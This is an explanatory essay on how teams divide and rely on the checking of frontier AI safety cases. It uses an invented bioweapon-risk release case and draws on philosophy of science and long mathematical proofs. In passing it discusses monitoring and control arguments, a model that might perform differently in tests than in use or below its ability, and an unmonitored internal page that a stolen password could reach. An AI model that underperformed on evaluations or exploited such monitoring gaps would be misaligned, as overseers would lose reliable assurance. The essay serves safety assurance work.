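# How teams divide the checking of AI safety cases, and how they rely on results they have not checked

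## What a safety case is and why no one person can check it

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and researchers and companies have more recently begun writing them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer inside or outside the company then normally examines the case before it goes to the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

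In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence shows that a system is safe. Test reports or a checklist of good practices that the developer followed are not enough without this explanation, and the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. The explanation consists of claims, which are statements that must hold for the conclusion to follow. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence, which can be a test result, a measurement, an analysis or a record. Arguments connect the levels. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that bridges the gap between what we know or assume and the claim under investigation. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

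### A small example

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant and wants to offer it to the public through its website for six months. The worry is that the assistant might help someone make a biological weapon. A very small safety case for the release could look like this (the company, the assistant and the numbers are invented):

- Top claim: for the next six months, public access to the assistant creates no unacceptable risk that it helps an untrained person make a biological weapon.
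  - Claim 1: the assistant cannot guide an untrained person through the hard steps.
    - Claim 1.1: the test tasks cover the steps that stop untrained people. Evidence: a written review by two virologists.
    - Claim 1.2: the assistant fails those tasks, even after extra training meant to bring out its best. Evidence: scores on 60 tasks.
    - Claim 1.3: the assistant performs as well in tests as it would in use. Evidence: measurements of the model's internal activity during the tests.
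    - Claim 1.4: the training data contained none of the laboratory protocols that the hard steps require. Evidence: the log of the program that filtered the data.
      - Defeater: the program searched English text only.
  - Claim 2: if the assistant does produce dangerous help, the company will notice and cut the user off in time. Evidence: a trial in which the monitoring software flagged 388 of 400 staged conversations.
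    - Defeater: company staff wrote the staged conversations, and real attackers may write differently.
  - Claim 3: no outsider can copy the model and run it without the monitoring. Evidence: the report of a hired team that tried to break in.

The monitoring is there in case the tests missed something. The other claims all depend on the security claim, since someone who stole a copy of the model could switch off the monitoring and train the model on the missing protocols.

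The two defeaters weaken different parts of the argument. The English-only search undermines a piece of evidence, because the program never searched text in Russian or Chinese, even if the log accurately records what it did. With the staged conversations, the evidence is sound (the software did flag 388 of them), but the inference from them to real attackers is in doubt. A defeater can also directly contradict a claim, as when a user publishes a working protocol that the assistant wrote.

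A safety case can hold even if some defeaters remain open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked AI case, some of them unresolved, and treats each unresolved one as showing where the case needs more evidence or argument. One entry is that two claims rest on the same method of testing by proxy and so lack independent support. Many of the listed defeaters would invalidate a case based only on what the system cannot do, but they matter less in this one because it relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. Similarly, the English-only gap in the invented assistant's case would be alarming if the company had only its tests, but it is tolerable if the monitoring and security are sound, which different specialists would have to check.

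### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage developers to assess their own systems thoroughly. Safety cases instead require developers to argue that their systems are safe, and nuclear power, aviation and defence all came to use them. Critics of safety cases say they create false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

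Two proposals from 2024 describe in detail how the method would apply to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the ordinary software and the human staff. It then lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Finally, it divides the whole into subsystems, assesses what each could do alone, and then assesses what they could do in combination. The paper also sorts the arguments for safety into four families. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system would prevent it from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves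 as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved at least as credible as human decision-makers. In the example, the claim about the hard steps is an inability argument, the monitoring is control, and the security claim is one of the assumptions about the setting.

Later that year Buhl and colleagues described four components of a safety case (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope) and sketched a case for a system of the time, based on the system's inability to cause a catastrophe. Both papers give illustrative figures for "safe enough". Clymer and colleagues suggest a probability of catastrophe below, say, 0.1% over the period of deployment, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues set the limit in their sketch at one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. For a one-year deployment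 those limits differ by a factor of ten thousand, so there was no agreement on what a case has to prove when the method was first applied to AI. In 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still called the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

### Who can check what

Even a single claim in a safety case can require several kinds of expertise. For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues say that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, must first work out how someone could use the system to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack. The model must fail even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and there must be reason to think that fine-tuning reveals what the model can do. The model must also remain incapable throughout the deployment. Finally,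 the red team must be about as resourceful as the people it is imitating. Clymer and colleagues single this out as hard to justify, because real users may wrap the model in helper software that no red team thought of. Someone who knows how pathogens behave in a laboratory may not have the other expertise this argument requires.

For the invented release, the division looks roughly like this.

| Claim | Who could check it | Who could not |
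|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover the hard steps | Virologists with laboratory experience | Capability testers, who can run the tasks but do not know where a beginner gets stuck |
| The assistant fails the tasks after extra training | Capability testers who know fine-tuning | Virologists, who can mark an answer but cannot tell whether better training would have raised the score |
| It performs as well in tests as in use | Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings | The virologists, the security engineers and the executives |
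| The training data held no relevant protocols | Data engineers together with a biologist | Outside experts without access to the data, however good they are |
| The monitoring catches misuse | Monitoring engineers together with people who have studied real attackers | Virologists, who recognise a dangerous answer but not the software's blind spots |
| No outsider can copy the model | Security engineers | Nearly everyone else who works on the case |

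The top claim has no row of its own because no specialty covers it. Someone has to judge whether the six claims together make the risk acceptable, and that person will lack expertise in most of them. Checking the data claim takes access as well as expertise. A university biologist may know exactly which protocols are dangerous but have no way to search the company's files.

Could one very able person, given enough time, learn everything needed to check a safety case? Philosophers of science have worked on a closely related question since the 1980s. The standard starting point is a paper about particle physics and authority by the American philosopher John Hardwig.

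### Hardwig's argument

The central example in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a physics article with 99 authors. The experiment measured charmed particles, which are short-lived, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team then split into five groups by region, looked at more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that counted. One group did about a third of the analysis, which took it about 60 person-years. The total is about 160 person-years even without the rest of the analysis, so no single physicist could have done the work in a lifetime. There would also have been no point in trying, since one physicist on the team told Hardwig that he expected another group to have a considerably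 better technique within three years. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced.

Hardwig draws the structure as a chain of people, and the chain fits the invented release closely:

- A, a virologist, knows that the tasks cover the hard steps.
- B, a security engineer, knows that no outsider can copy the model.
- C, a capability tester, knows that A knows this about the tasks. She also knows that, if A is right, the assistant's low scores mean that it cannot guide an untrained person.
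- D, who writes the safety case, knows that B knows about the security and that C knows about the inability. He also knows that the two together support the top claim.
- E, the executive who approves the release, knows that D knows the top claim.

The data, monitoring and interpretability claims would each add more letters to the chain. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence. Hardwig sees three possible answers to the question of whether anybody knows that the release is safe enough.

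One option is to say that nobody knows. This keeps the old rule that a person who knows something must have the evidence for it, but it implies that most modern research has never produced knowledge, since nearly all of it comes from chains like this one. Hardwig leaves the option open to "a courageous enough epistemologist" but does not find it attractive. For the company, it would mean that E approves a release that no one knows to be safe. Requiring only well-founded confidence from E, instead of knowledge, does not help much. Hardwig builds the same chain out of "good reasons to believe" before he uses the word "know", and E has no more direct evidence for a confident belief than for a certain one.

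Another answer is that D and E do know, through the others. But then people can know things without having the evidence for them, and perhaps without fully understanding them. I think a second problem is more serious for safety work. If E is a layperson about virology, she can object to the choice of tasks, but only someone with A's training can judge whether the objection is good. To be rational, she has to let the expert dismiss it, even if it still seems good to her. So the people best placed to dismiss an objection are often the people who did the work in question. Hardwig allows an exception for doubts about the expert as a witness: that he has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for his colleagues. He thinks such doubts carry more weight coming from laypeople than from peers, because peers can test the argument itself. The exception is plainly important in a company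 that wants to ship a product.

The remaining answer is that the group knows. A, B, C, D and E together hold all the evidence, so this answer keeps the old rule that a knower must have the evidence, and D and E may say "we know" but not "I know". It gives up the idea that only an individual can be a knower. De Ridder (2014) defends a version of this answer in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, arguing that scientists can depend on one another so strongly that only the group meets the standard of justification that knowledge requires. Hardwig finds this answer easier to accept than knowledge without evidence, but also disturbing, partly because it threatens individual responsibility. That is a difficulty for a safety case, because someone has to sign it.

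The choice between the last two answers matters less for checking than one might expect. Under either answer, each line of appeals to authority has to end with a person who has the evidence, and E can at least ask who that person is. She can also ask other experts about A, though as Hardwig points out, this only makes her depend on more people.

Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), emphasises trust. According to Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014), Hardwig defends the principle that if one person knows that another knows something, the first knows it too. He admits that such knowledge has a kind of "blindness", since only other people may have the reasons for it, but argues that the alternatives are worse. These are now scepticism, group knowledge and the odd idea that a person can know something only by ignoring most of the best evidence. Kappel objects that the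 principle needs no such defence because it is close to trivial. Whatever B knows is true, so if D knows that B knows the model is secure, D can infer that it is secure and therefore knows it too.

Kappel thinks the difficulty comes earlier, because D usually does not know that B knows. D has B's report and little more. Hardwig thought that neither self-interest nor the policing of fraud gives scientists enough reason to be sure of each other, and concluded that a scientific community "has no alternative to trust". Other philosophers think he is too pessimistic, since researchers may have decent evidence about which specialists are reliable. Kappel proposes that D can know on trust if B is in fact competent and honest, D's way of choosing whom to trust tends to pick out reliable people, and D would stop trusting B if shown strong enough contrary evidence. Kappel calls such evidence a defeater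 too. For example, D might learn that B's team is careless in general, that it overlooked one server this time, or that a copy of the model has appeared on the internet.

### Dependence, reliance and trust

A person is epistemically dependent when her reasons for a belief include other people's results that she has not checked. Different kinds of dependence call for different remedies. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, which draws partly on field observation, calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work and to assess it in depth, and translucent if she has that expertise.

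A second capability tester who accepts the scores on the 60 tasks without rerunning anything is translucently dependent on the first, because she could repeat the tests herself. Her dependence on the virologists is opaque, because she can't tell whether they picked the right steps, however closely she reads their review. The kind of dependence varies with both the person and the result, so the same scores that are translucent to her are opaque to the security engineer. Wagenknecht stresses that there is also a grey zone. The tester probably knows enough about neural networks to follow the interpretability team's report and catch a gross mistake, but not enough to do the measurements.

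Time and access are enough to overcome translucent dependence, but overcoming opaque dependence takes years of training or another expert. Translucent dependence can still cause harm. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, describes a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had been inventing data. She had been reviewing his original data but stopped once the exciting early results came in.

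Reliance is using a result without having checked it, in the expectation that it is right. Trust is reliance on a person or group whom others can hold answerable for the result. The company relies on the program that filtered the training data, and it trusts the data team, whose head signed a statement that the log is complete. If the program has a bug, the company can fix it, but if the head of the team knew about the unfiltered Russian and Chinese text and signed anyway, the company has a complaint against a person. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar distinction to the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is, with candidates such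 as goodwill, self-interest and moral commitment. Answerability is a practical choice because a reviewer can look up who signed.

Machery distinguishes trust from reliance differently, in a way that affects how far a safety case can depend on its experts. He says we trust a scientist when we act on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports, and rely on her when we assume only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A lost hiker relies on an unsure stranger in this sense when he follows the stranger's directions but asks again on meeting someone else. Machery argues that science needs only reliance, so researchers who find their trust unjustified can carry on without it.

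That may well be right for research, where people can correct a wrong result later, but it works less well for E. On the weaker attitude she believes only that each of the six claims might be true, which is not enough to conclude that the release is safe enough. She can still adopt the hiker's habit of asking again. This is easy for the choice of test tasks, because the company can hire two more virologists. For the interpretability measurements, the company may first have to let an outsider look inside the model.

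## How specialists rely on results they cannot check

Asking again is one partial check, a limited test of someone else's result without redoing the work. Researchers use several others, and much of the evidence about how they use them comes from Wagenknecht, who observes research groups and interviews their members. Her *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* distinguishes opaque from translucent dependence. According to Jebeile's *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* (2018), that distinction drew on a molecular biology laboratory and a planetary science group. For *Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust* (2014), Wagenknecht observed and interviewed a team of natural scientists at a Danish university in 2010 and 2011.

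Wagenknecht found that collaborating scientists did not trust each other completely, whereas Hardwig had thought that their trust was partly blind. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, summarises her as finding that trust was rarely a scientist's only reason for accepting a result. Scientists usually also had some first-hand evidence, a sense of whether the result fitted what they already knew, and some confidence in institutions such as peer review. The Danish team she studied got on well and published a lot together, so it shows little about how people check colleagues they distrust. Field observation shows which checks people use, but it does not measure how many errors those checks catch.

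### Checking without redoing the work

A scientist who receives a colleague's result can ask how he got it, then press him on the points that matter for her own work. She is looking for what Wagenknecht calls explanatory responsiveness, which means that the colleague answers from real knowledge of the subject and in terms that fit her needs. The check takes only time and a colleague who is willing to talk. In the invented release of the AI assistant, the executive could ask the virologists why they left a certain step out of the test tasks, and what would change their minds. Vague or shifting answers would suggest that they had not thought about it. A good question can also bring out a condition missing from the written report. But an expert who is fluent and wrong will pass, and the questioning will miss any problem that neither side thinks to raise. Rolin notes that some scientists also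 watch their colleagues work. A visitor who knows what careful handling looks like may notice carelessness that no conversation would reveal.

A recipient can also check whether a result conflicts with what her own field leads her to expect. This takes only the result and her existing knowledge, and it can catch gross errors such as a wrong unit or a swapped sample. Jebeile observes that scientists commonly start to doubt a colleague's data when their own work with it gives unexpected or inaccurate results. The check misses errors that leave the result plausible, and it may be even more likely to miss errors that make the result more welcome, as happened with the postdoc's invented data in Machery's example. It is also weak where dependence is most opaque. A virologist, for example, has no expectations about the internal activity of a neural network.

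Redoing a small sample requires access to the raw material and enough skill to repeat part of the work, so it mostly suits translucent dependence. For example, a second capability tester could re-mark some of the assistant's answers to the 60 tasks. If the first tester marked three of them wrongly, the second will miss all three mistakes about 72% of the time when she re-marks six tasks at random, and 29% of the time when she re-marks twenty. Small samples are therefore likely to miss rare faults, though they are good at finding common ones. Even re-marking all 60 answers would not reveal a task that nobody thought to include.

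Comparing independent routes to the same quantity takes more work, since somebody has to do most of it twice. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) point out in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that ATLAS and CMS, two projects at the physics laboratory CERN, discovered the Higgs boson independently. When two routes use different equipment, people and assumptions, their agreement is evidence against any fault that only one of them has. An executive with almost no expertise can see whether two numbers match, but she cannot easily tell whether the routes are independent. If two teams calibrated their instruments against the same faulty standard, they would share an error, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

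Someone who cannot test a result at all can still judge its supplier by his past work, his letters of recommendation and his institution's reputation. This helps to exclude careless and incompetent suppliers, but it misses a good laboratory's first serious mistake. It is also weak against dishonesty. Rolin argues that scientists look for evidence that a collaborator is competent but assume he is honest until they have a reason to doubt it. She thinks they are right to do so, because it is wrong to doubt a colleague's honesty without a reason. That assumption is harder to defend in a company that will earn money from a release. A supplier's record also contains only the errors that somebody found, so it will show none if nobody ever checked his work.

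Finally, a researcher can learn enough of the other field to ask good questions. Andersen (2016), in *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science*, calls this interlocking expertise, which is a basic grasp of another field's main categories and concepts, enough to connect its results with one's own. Physicists and chemists who study nanocrystals together need more of it than a group of condensed matter physicists, who already share most of their training. It may take months to acquire and is most useful where two pieces of work join. A virologist who learned how fine-tuning works could ask what material the testers used for the extra training, and might discover that they used textbook questions and no laboratory protocols.

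Someone who studies a colleague's field will learn a simplified version of it, so she will miss errors in the details. Andersen accepts that she still has to defer to the experts. *Epistemic dependence in interdisciplinary groups* (Andersen and Wagenknecht, 2013) likewise describes specialists who each contribute from their own area and defer to their colleagues in others. Andersen also sees a wider problem for science, which has traditionally relied on criticism from peers who could each have produced the result themselves. The more fields a project combines, the fewer such peers it has.

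### What expertise alone cannot open up

Jebeile found sources of opacity other than a lack of expertise when she studied the Herschel Space Observatory, a European telescope that made observations between 2009 and 2013. Herschel's images were produced in several steps. Its three instruments turned light into electronic signals, which the satellite stored and sent to the ground. An operations centre in Darmstadt did the first processing and passed the data to a science centre in Madrid and to three instrument teams. Their software corrected for the instruments' quirks, converted the signals into physical units and combined measurements at different wavelengths. Astronomers then processed the data further for their own questions. Each step used the previous step's output, so an early error could pass through the whole chain.

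One source of opacity was undisclosed data. In return for helping to build the system, research groups received observing time and exclusive access to the resulting data for ten to twenty months. During that time, a fully qualified astronomer in another group could not check their work.

Industrial property also limited what scientists could check. Herschel's star tracker, which helped establish where the telescope was pointing, was less accurate in orbit than it should have been. The supplier refused to reveal the manufacturer's specifications, and the scientists never found out how the device worked. Instead, they measured the pointing errors themselves over several campaigns and improved the accuracy to about one arcsecond.

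The last source was numerical calculation. The people who used the processing software had mostly not written it and often had no chance to read it carefully. Even those who had read it could not follow the calculation, because the computer performs far too many steps far too fast, although each step is understandable. If something looks wrong in the final image, an astronomer may be unable to tell whether the calibration, the measurement or the processing caused it.

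Jebeile argues that people could rely on the images because the instrument was robust, meaning that it worked reliably and durably and its outputs reflected the true values of what it measured. She suggests that a group can recognise robustness when users stop coming back with odd results and developers no longer need to revise the software. Reaching that point with Herschel took two to four years, depending on the product. At the end of the mission, scientists noticed errors on the maps that came from the processing, so they revised the software and ran it again. The astrophysicist Vera Könyves, who knew something of all the fields involved, sped up the process by anticipating what users would ask of the developers. Once the revisions stopped, other astronomers could use the data without knowing how the early steps worked.

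The end of the back-and-forth is a weak sign by itself, because people also stop asking questions when they run out of money or patience. It meant more for Herschel because users were working with the maps and could see when something looked wrong. The evidence also comes from a single case study, for which Jebeile drew on discussions with Könyves and one other astrophysicist.

### A proof that nobody has read

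Some mathematical proofs are too long for anyone to read from beginning to end, although proofs should be easier to check than satellite measurements because a mathematician can write down every inference. The best-studied example is the classification of finite simple groups.

A group is a set with an operation that combines its elements under a few simple rules. The rotations of a cube form a group, since one rotation followed by another is again a rotation. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem gives the complete list of finite simple groups, which consists of three families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. According to *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012), more than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof over more than 30 years. When they declared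 it complete in 1981, it ran to between 300 and 500 articles and between 5,000 and 10,000 pages. These ranges are wide because not even the leaders knew exactly which papers made up the proof.

For a long time nobody directed the work. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, describes a plan that the American mathematician Daniel Gorenstein presented in Chicago in 1972. The plan was to suppose that the list was incomplete, take the smallest simple group missing from it, and divide the possibilities for that group into cases and subcases, so that any unknown group would have to show up somewhere. Gorenstein explained which cases existing papers already covered, which were open and where he expected trouble. Mathematicians told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan had looked good but completely unrealistic. But it let a newcomer work on a single case, and Gorenstein kept track of progress.

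The mathematicians relied heavily on partial checks of each other's cases. One who reviewed a 260-page paper by Gorenstein and two co-authors admitted that he had neither read nor followed all of it. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and later told an interviewer that the referee had the same difficulty. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, who draw these examples from Steingart's history, describe two ways the mathematicians justified their confidence anyway.

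The proof was full of small mistakes, which the mathematicians called local errors, and Walter was notorious for making them. The mathematicians accepted these errors as long as experts could correct them with known methods and without changing the result. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this property fixability. They point out that the line between local and serious errors is unclear, so a sceptic could say that the word "local" merely makes errors sound harmless.

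The mathematicians trusted that serious mistakes would have been found, because so many people had approached the problem from so many angles that somebody would surely have noticed a major error by now. Most of us reason this way about the news when we assume that we would have heard if a war had broken out. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has worked out when this inference gives knowledge. A source must exist that would report the fact and is reliable about it, enough time must have passed, no report must have arrived, and the person drawing the inference must be in a position to receive one. Group theorists met some of these conditions better than others. A new sporadic group would certainly have made a publishable paper, but mathematicians do not systematically report errors in old papers.

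### The quasithin gap

While experts were reasoning in this way, a large part of the proof was missing. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, pictures the strategy as a box with four compartments: small odd, small even, large odd and large even. The small even groups are called quasithin. A group is quasithin if none of its 2-local subgroups contains more than two independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order. The 2-local subgroups are, roughly, the parts of the group that leave some smaller subgroup of size 2, 4, 8 and so on in place.

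Someone had partly worked through this case but had not published the work, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call what existed in 1981 a faulty proof sketch. Even so, Walter Feit, one of the main contributors to the classification, wrote in 1983 that most experts considered the proof essentially correct. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually worked through the whole case and published about 1,200 pages on it in 2004. *The Classification* reports that they found nothing new there. Other gaps had come to light over those two decades, but Aschbacher wrote that most were quickly eliminated, in an article extracted in the University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*.

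The experts were right that the theorem was true but wrong to think its proof was complete. The quasithin gap did not harm people who used the classification between 1981 and 2004, but they could not have known at the time that it wouldn't. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists around 1980 may have had a justified belief that there were no serious errors, but not knowledge. A direct search for missing groups would not have settled the matter either. When a colleague asked John Thompson, another leading contributor, whether he could find a missing group if his entry to heaven depended on it, he said he would have no chance. *The Classification* also includes the worry that someone working on one case may have ruled out a real group because he did not believe it existed.

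Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that the theorem is true from knowing its proof. An individual can know that it is true by trusting the word of the people who proved it, just as members of the public can know that the Higgs boson exists by relying on CERN. Knowing the proof requires understanding it and being able to carry it out, which no individual can do. They argue that the community of group theorists did know the proof by 2004, because its members knew all the parts between them and some of them knew how the parts fitted together. Their account is a modest version of Hardwig's idea that the group knows, since it does not require the community to be an agent with its own intentions. They leave open whether anyone yet knows that no serious errors remain.

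Knowledge of this kind can disappear. If nobody is left who understands one part of the proof, the community no longer knows the proof, and may be unable to fix local errors in that part. This is one reason Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out in the early 1980s to rewrite the whole proof in one place. The old proof relied on articles that cited work nobody had ever published. In 2018 Solomon reported that seven of an expected twelve volumes had appeared. The new proof relies on Aschbacher and Smith for the quasithin groups, but its first volume had assigned slightly more groups to that case than they eventually covered. The original papers cover the remaining groups, but not in the form the new proof needs. Solomon wrote that the completion date depended most heavily on this problem.

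### From twelve referees to a proof assistant

Another long proof received a much more thorough review. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The proof, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, consisted of about 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who ran a seminar on it and checked many individual statements. Every statement they checked was correct, though checking one sometimes took weeks. After about four years Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that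 the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

The referees reached their 99% figure by testing many steps, including some that looked doubtful at first, and inferring that the rest were probably sound too. Jebeile's sign of robustness would be misleading here, because the referees ended their exchange with Hales from exhaustion, not because they had no doubts left.

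Hales wanted certainty, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to have a computer check every step. It used a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Someone has to write out the proof in enough detail for the program to check, which takes an enormous amount of work. Flyspeck finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017 as *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*. They corrected errors in the original proof, none of which overturned the theorem.

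A reader of the formal proof relies mostly on the core of the main proof assistant, HOL Light, rather than on twelve referees. That core is a few hundred lines of code that many people have studied. The reader also has to check that the formal statement really expresses the Kepler conjecture, but the statement and its definitions are short enough to read. The team did part of the case analysis in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated the statement of its result into HOL Light by hand, so a person has to check that translation too.

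### Which checks work for a safety case

A proof assistant could do only a small part of this for a safety case. If the developer wrote the claims in a formal language, the program could confirm that the top claim follows from the claims below it. It could not confirm that the test tasks cover the steps that stop untrained people, or that real attackers write like the staff who staged the 400 conversations, because those are claims about the world. Someone without the relevant expertise can only partly check them.

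Probing explanations and learning some of the other field should carry over best, because these methods work on people, and people produce most of the evidence in a safety case. Whoever writes the safety case is a natural candidate for the role Könyves played with Herschel. But specialists can explain less about their results here than in most sciences. The capability testers can explain how they ran the 60 tasks but not fully why the assistant failed them, because no one can follow the calculation inside a large neural network from input to answer.

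Specialists can re-mark a sample to check anything the company can count, such as test answers, staged conversations or entries in the data filter's log. Outsiders may be unable to check some results because the company refuses to show them the training data, or because a supplier keeps the workings of the monitoring software secret.

Specialists get less help from what their own field leads them to expect, since little is settled about what a new model can do. But virologists do know which laboratory steps are harder than others. If the assistant fails an easy step and succeeds at a much harder one, the test is probably flawed or the assistant is performing below its ability. The virologists can notice this without understanding how the testers produced the scores.

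Some claims can be checked in a second, independent way. Besides running the test tasks, the company could ask untrained volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory work with the assistant's help. If they did no better than people without the assistant, that would support the low test scores. But if the same two virologists chose the steps for both the test tasks and the volunteer trial, any step they overlooked would be missing from both, so the company should have different experts design the trial. The company has no comparable second check on the claim about real attackers until real attacks occur.

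The supplier's record is the least useful of the six for the top claim, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose a team has approved ten releases, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is far above any limit that Buhl or Clymer and their colleagues suggest. The team would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record. Its record on smaller, more frequent predictions is more informative, such as how often users got a model to do something the testers had said it could not do.

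The group theorists' argument from silence, that someone would have reported a serious error by now, is weaker still when applied to a safety case. A safety case may have only a handful of readers, with a few weeks to check it before the release, and confidentiality agreements may stop some of them from reporting what they find. Even with more than 100 mathematicians having worked on the classification, the quasithin gap stayed open for over two decades after they declared the proof complete.

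Some errors in a safety case can also be fixed. The English-only search of the training data is like a local error, because the company can search the other languages while the monitoring and security still work. But if a mistake in the security claim lets an outsider copy the model, the company can repair its servers but can't get the copy back.

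## Splitting a safety argument into parts that can be checked separately

Before anyone can check part of a safety case, its writers have to decide which results they need and who is responsible for each one. If they divide the work badly, a claim can be missed because two specialists each think the other has dealt with it.

### Owners, assumptions and guarantees

In the invented release, the top claim is that the release creates no unacceptable risk. The person writing the case breaks it into claims about inability, monitoring and security, and finds a named owner to answer for each branch of the argument. Each owner writes down what the branch guarantees to the rest of the case and what it assumes. Some of the assumptions are interface assumptions, which one branch relies on and another should establish. Finally, someone checks that the guarantees cover the assumptions.

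| Branch | Owner | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Head of capability testing | No outsider can train the assistant on the missing laboratory protocols | The assistant cannot guide an untrained person through the hard steps |
| Monitoring | Head of the monitoring team | Every conversation an outsider has with the assistant passes through the monitoring software | If the assistant gives dangerous help, the company notices and cuts the user off in time |
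| Security | Head of security | The company runs the model only on its own servers | No outsider can copy the model |

The security guarantee covers the inability branch's assumption, because the website offers no training and an outsider would need their own copy of the model to train it. It does not cover the monitoring branch's assumption, because an outsider with a stolen staff password could talk to the assistant on the company's own servers through an unmonitored internal test page. The security guarantee would still hold because nothing was copied, and the monitoring software would still flag 97% of the staged conversations in its trial. All three owners could therefore pass a strict review of their own branches while the top claim remained in doubt.

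Real accidents have started with mismatches like this, but this one is easy to fix if somebody notices it before the release. The monitoring team could extend the software to the internal page, or the head of security could widen her guarantee from copying the model to any unauthorised use of it, though she would then also need evidence about stolen passwords. Her own assumption about the servers concerns how the company operates, so it belongs in the description of the setting, where the operations staff can confirm it.

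Engineers call a pair of lists like this a contract. The idea was already familiar in software. Meyer named it "design by contract" and recommended it for describing and checking software libraries, according to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015). *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) extends contracts to safety arguments, so that a team can make the case for its own component without knowing about the others. In that scheme, each assumption must rest on something at least as strict, either another part's guarantee or another assumption. When a guarantee G supports an assumption A, the notation is G ⊑ A, read as "G refines A", which means that A holds in every situation where G holds.

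A reviewer can test this by looking for a situation where the guarantee is true but the assumption is false, such as the stolen password. Finding that situation takes some knowledge of how the company works. *Modular Assurance* likewise treats checking that the contracts are sufficient as work that depends on the field, separate from producing the evidence inside each component.

### Two standard notations

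Engineers usually draw a large safety argument as a diagram, and one standard notation is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). The outline of the invented release listed claims and evidence but left out the arguments between them. In CAE, an argument under the top claim would give the reason the three branches are enough to support it, for example that an untrained person could get dangerous help only from the company's own service or from a stolen copy. A side-warrant justifies that step. The justification might be that the sub-claims are complete, that they do not interact, or that the theory behind the step applies (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

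The other is goal structuring notation, or GSN. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, a piece of evidence is called a solution, and a strategy describes the inference from supporting goals to the goal above them. Authors can attach assumptions, justifications and context, such as the environment in which the system will run. They can also mark a goal as undeveloped to show that its support is still missing. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

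GSN has symbols for dividing an argument among teams. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the example of a system with two components, each with its own argument module, and a contract module linking the two. A module can also cite an away goal, which is a goal supported in another module. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes away goals as a way to organise large or complex arguments.

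In the invented release, the monitoring module would cite the away goal "every outsider's conversation passes through the monitoring software". The contract module would have to name which goal in the security module supports it, and the nearest one is "no outsider can copy the model". A careful reader can see that the two goals differ when they are side by side, but a hurried author could still connect them in the diagram, which would then look complete.

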